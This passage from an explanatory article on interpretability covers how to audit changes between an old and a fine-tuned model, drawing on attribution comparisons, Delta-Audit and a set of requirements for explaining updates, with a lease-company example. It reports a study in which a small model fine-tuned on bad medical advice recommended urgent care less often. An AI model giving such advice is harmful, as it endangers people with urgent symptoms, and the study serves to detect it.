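Checks like this are necessary but not sufficient, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), and *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) warns against using them as the main criterion for choosing a method. Hanawa and colleagues found that one gradient method, the Fisher kernel, passed, but its top-ranked training example belonged to the predicted class only 23 per cent of the time, compared with 99.6 per cent for the cosine similarity of gradients. However, matching the predicted class shows only how plausible the examples look, and the gradient formula itself favours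 examples with the same label.

### The attribution method affects the result

Two explanation methods that depend on the model can still give different estimates of how much an update changed its explanations. In the X-ray study, Elangovan and Ting explained each classification with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, which both highlight regions of an image. They measured the overlap between the regions highlighted before and after fine-tuning, where 1 means identical regions.

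| Classifier | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 had the most stable with Grad-CAM++. For InceptionV3's COVID-19 images, the overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 came last with both methods, so the paper overstates the difference when it describes it as a complete reversal of the ranking.

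Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim about stability should either name the attribution method or rest on several methods. They argue that choosing one good method isn't enough, because there are no agreed criteria for choosing it. They largely accept that methods normally disagree because they measure different things, and argue that this makes a general claim from one method even harder to defend.

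Methods for finding training examples disagree too. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compared 12 of them on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients, agreed moderately on the full ranking of the training data, while methods that used different kinds agreed little, and how much they agreed depended on the task. If the lease company changed its attribution method along with its model, it couldn't tell which change had altered the list.

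This is a reason to give the one-step training test more weight than overlap. The attribution method determines which leases enter the test, but their effect on "No" doesn't depend on how the company found them. The result does depend on the size of the training step, so the company has to use the same settings for both models.

### Subtracting one explanation from another

For feature attributions, a developer can calculate the change directly. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, replace one feature at a time with its average value and record how much the model's score for a class falls. They do this for both models and subtract:

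change in a feature's score = its score in the new model − its score in the old model

They then compare the top ten features in the two models and check whether the explanations changed most for the inputs whose outputs changed most. As a control, they compare a model with itself, which should give an overlap of 1.

One study tested 45 pairs of small models, such as random forests, on three standard datasets. Some updates changed only a technical setting that should barely affect the results, and in several of these pairs the top ten features stayed the same. Larger changes to the type of model produced large changes in the explanations. In the best case, the size of the change in the explanation correlated at 0.998 with the size of the change in the output.

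That correlation is partly built into the arithmetic. Write f for the old model, g for the new one, x for the input, and x′ for the input with one feature replaced. The change in that feature's score is

[g(x) − g(x′)] − [f(x) − f(x′)] = [g(x) − f(x)] − [g(x′) − f(x′)]

The first bracket on the right is the change in the output, and it appears in every feature's calculation. Explanations and outputs can therefore change together even if the explanation reveals little about why the output changed.

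The overlap measure has a similar weakness. One dataset has only 13 features, so any two lists of ten must share at least seven, which gives a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.54. Hemmat and Fatemi suggest treating an update as harmless if the overlap is above 0.9 and the other measures are low. They offer these thresholds only for small tables of data and leave language models to future work.

Raw influence scores are less suited to subtraction, so the lease company should compare the documents' ranks or test their effects directly.

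### Explaining the change itself

If the lease company finds that both an answer and its explanation changed, it still doesn't know what the update did to cause this. Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that the change itself needs an explanation that takes into account the old model, the new model and the update between them. They set out ten requirements, which this table applies to the leases. The last column gives their view of what is possible for someone who can only send text to the models and read the replies.

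| Requirement | For the lease company | With text access only |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned measurement | Use the same prompts and scoring for both models | Possible |
| Localization | Find where in the model the change lies | Only by type of input |
| Contrastive relevance | Find differences that go with changed answers | Possible, in less detail |
| Robustness | Repeat the analysis with reworded questions | Possible |
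| Specificity to the update | Compare with a placebo update | Needs a placebo model |
| Causal verifiability | Test the proposed cause by changing it | Only by changing prompts |
| Operability | Find something that would reverse the change | Only outside the model |
| Onset localization | Find when the cause appeared during fine-tuning | Needs intermediate checkpoints |
| Traceability | Link each claim to its data and settings | Partly possible |
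| Clarity and calibrated claims | Distinguish correlations from tested causes | Possible |

They illustrated the requirements with a small model they fine-tuned on bad medical advice. On 93 prompts that described urgent symptoms, the original model recommended urgent care 29.0 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model 10.8 per cent. A placebo model, fine-tuned in the same way on correct medical advice, recommended it 36.6 per cent of the time, not significantly different from the original. Fine-tuning on medical text therefore doesn't explain the drop by itself, and the bad advice probably caused it.

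To locate the change, the researchers compared the two models' internal activity layer by layer and found the largest difference in the third-to-last layer. Copying the original model's activity in that layer into the fine-tuned model raised the urgent-care rate from 10.8 to 22.6 per cent. Copying in the other direction lowered the original model's rate from 29.0 to 10.8 per cent. Copying an early layer's activity did not significantly restore the rate. This is good evidence that the late layer was involved in the change.

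The evidence about training examples is weaker. For one reply that recommended relaxing and waiting, Ciaperoni and colleagues ranked the fine-tuning examples by the cosine similarity of their gradients. The top example described shortness of breath and jaw discomfort, attributed them to anxiety or muscle strain, and advised waiting. Most of the other top ten followed the same pattern. These examples are consistent with the change in behaviour, but the researchers did not retrain the model without them to see whether it would still give the reply.

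One of the three objections the paper considers is that explanations of a single model are enough. The reply is convincing because nobody can tell from the new model alone whether a pattern was there before the update, as the word scores for "headache" and "mild" showed.

A second objection is that developers can test behaviour without explaining it. Ciaperoni and colleagues answer that such tests show what changed but not why, so they can't predict the next change or point to a remedy. The experiment partly supports this. The researchers used the comparison to find an adjustment to the model's internal activity that made its advice safer, but they did not use it to predict a later change. An employee who only wants to know whether the old leases still support "No" may not need to know why the model changed.

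The third objection is that researchers already have methods for comparing models. The paper responds that, without common requirements, these methods can give plausible but incompatible results. It acknowledges that its own example doesn't meet all ten requirements, because the researchers did not analyse intermediate checkpoints and so don't know when the change began.

### What the tests cost and what access they need

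The costs below are for the lease company's procedure, with word scores and copied activity added for comparison.

| Test | Main cost | Model access | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the answer and its rival | A few short runs per question | Output probabilities | None |
| Old five, random sets and positive control | One training step per set | Parameters | Only the documents in the sets |
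| New list | Gradients for all candidate documents | Parameters | All candidates |
| Repeated training and placebo | One fine-tuning run and one new list each | Parameters | Old leases and unrelated documents |
| Random parameters | One new list, with no training | The model's architecture and code | All candidates |
| Word scores by deletion | One run per word | Output probabilities | None |
| Copied internal activity | A few runs per question | Both models' internal activity | None |

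The one-step tests take little training. A random set doesn't depend on the question, so the company can train 99 copies once and score all 168 answers on each. In total, the new model's copies process fewer than 3,000 documents in training, compared with 4,000 for the update. That total includes the random sets, the old and new sets, the positive controls and the extra subletting sets for the employee's question. The 19 repeated runs and 5 placebo runs take about 24 times as much training as the update, and each run also needs a new list. A company that can't do that much training can do fewer runs and make a weaker claim.

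New lists may come to require less computation. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* describes a method that avoids calculating a gradient for every training example. It adjusts the model in two opposite directions and compares the two resulting models' losses on the training data. The company would still need the parameters and the training documents.

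If a supplier runs the model and returns only text and probabilities, the company can check whether the model still answers "No", measure that answer's lead and delete words from the clause. It can't make a new list of training examples, and it can run the one-step test only if the supplier offers a suitable training service. The company could put the five old leases in the prompt and see whether "No" becomes more likely, but that would measure the effect of having the leases in the prompt, not the effect of training on them. If the supplier returns only text, the company has to estimate probabilities by asking each question many times and counting the answers.

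Controls matter just as much when researchers can see only a model's replies. Ciaperoni and colleagues repeated their medical experiment this way on Llama-3.1-8B. Adding "but it's probably something serious" to the prompts made the original model recommend urgent care significantly more often, but made little difference to the model trained on bad medical advice. The researchers could not attribute this lost sensitivity to the medical data, because a placebo model fine-tuned on creative writing showed no significant increase either.

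The placebo result doesn't prove that any fine-tuning would have this effect. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 4.3 percentage points to a rise of 12.9, and the original model's ran from a rise of 2.2 to a rise of 17.2. The placebo model may therefore have responded to the warning about as much as the original did. Telling these possibilities apart would take more prompts and more than one placebo model. An outside user can get the placebo models only if the supplier provides them or allows fine-tuning.
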